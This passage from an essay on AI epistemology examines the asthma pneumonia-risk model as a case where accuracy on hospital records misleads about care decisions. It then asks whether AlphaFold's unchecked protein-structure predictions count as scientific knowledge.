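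Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma died in intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. Suppose also that 20% of the patients with asthma would have died at home. A program that predicted a 5% death rate for patients with asthma would pass any test on the hospital's records, but a hospital that used it to send these patients home would quadruple their death rate. Durán treats the case as evidence that statistical accuracy is not enough, because doctors assumed that the program was comparing patients who received the same care.

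Rudin's side can point out that researchers found the danger by reading the rules, before anyone was hurt. Caruana and colleagues later built an accurate model in which doctors could see and remove the effect of asthma on its predictions. London's side can answer that the researchers had tested the wrong claim. The records showed how patients fared with their usual care, but the hospital needed to know how they would fare if it followed the program. A randomised trial would have measured that directly.

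The trial would have been more reliable, but patients might have died in it. Reading the rules was safer, but it worked only because doctors already knew asthma was dangerous. They could easily have missed a harmful rule that looked sensible. It makes sense to read a model first where possible and then test it in use. If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, a hospital has little reason to choose the opaque one. If it is less accurate, the hospital has to weigh the extra errors against those doctors might catch by reading it.

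### Does AlphaFold produce knowledge?

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. By 2020 the main public database held about 170,000 structures, most of them from slow and expensive experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had predicted more than 200 million by 2024. Scientists often use these predictions without checking them. For example, they may look for molecules that fit a predicted structure and then test the molecules but not the structure.

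*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether such unchecked predictions are scientific knowledge. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they derive this from a known theory, but no one knows a general principle that determines how proteins fold. The paper argues that a high success rate can't make up for the lack of such a principle, because someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose.

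AlphaFold would usually give a different answer for a protein with a different shape. A lottery ticket holder who expects to lose would expect to lose just as much if the ticket were the winner, so the comparison is not quite fair. AlphaFold's prediction is more like a thermometer reading than a bet, at least for the kinds of protein on which researchers have tested it against experiments.

The paper's own, more radical suggestion is that AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of protein folding, and that this principle is part of scientific knowledge even though no human knows it. The paper relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that science as a whole can know things that no individual scientist does, if the claims have passed checks that promote truth and other research can build on them.

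Bird's view fits the predicted structures well, since anyone can look them up and use them, but it fits the hidden principle badly, because nobody can state it, check it or apply it to anything else. AlphaFold's success also doesn't show that AlphaFold contains a single principle, as very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. It seems simpler to say that a well-tested method can give knowledge of particular structures without a known theory behind it. The paper considers a similar proposal and objects that it shows only that the predictions are reliable, though for a reliabilist that is enough.

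Whether it matters if we call such predictions "knowledge" is a separate question. If 5% of the predictions for some kind of protein were seriously wrong, a team that used 1,000 of them should expect about 50 bad ones. If the team is looking for drugs, later tests will catch many of these, because a molecule designed for the wrong shape will probably not work. A scientist whose whole conclusion depends on one predicted structure has a much stronger reason to check it by experiment.

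A scientist can know a protein's structure without understanding why it folds that way. The Nobel committee honoured AlphaFold's creators in 2024 for solving the problem of "predicting proteins' complex structures", but biologists had also wanted to know how a protein's chain of amino acids determines its shape. A chemist looking for a molecule that fits a pocket in the protein doesn't need that explanation, but a biologist who wants to know why the same chain sometimes folds wrongly and causes disease can't get the answer from the finished shape alone.
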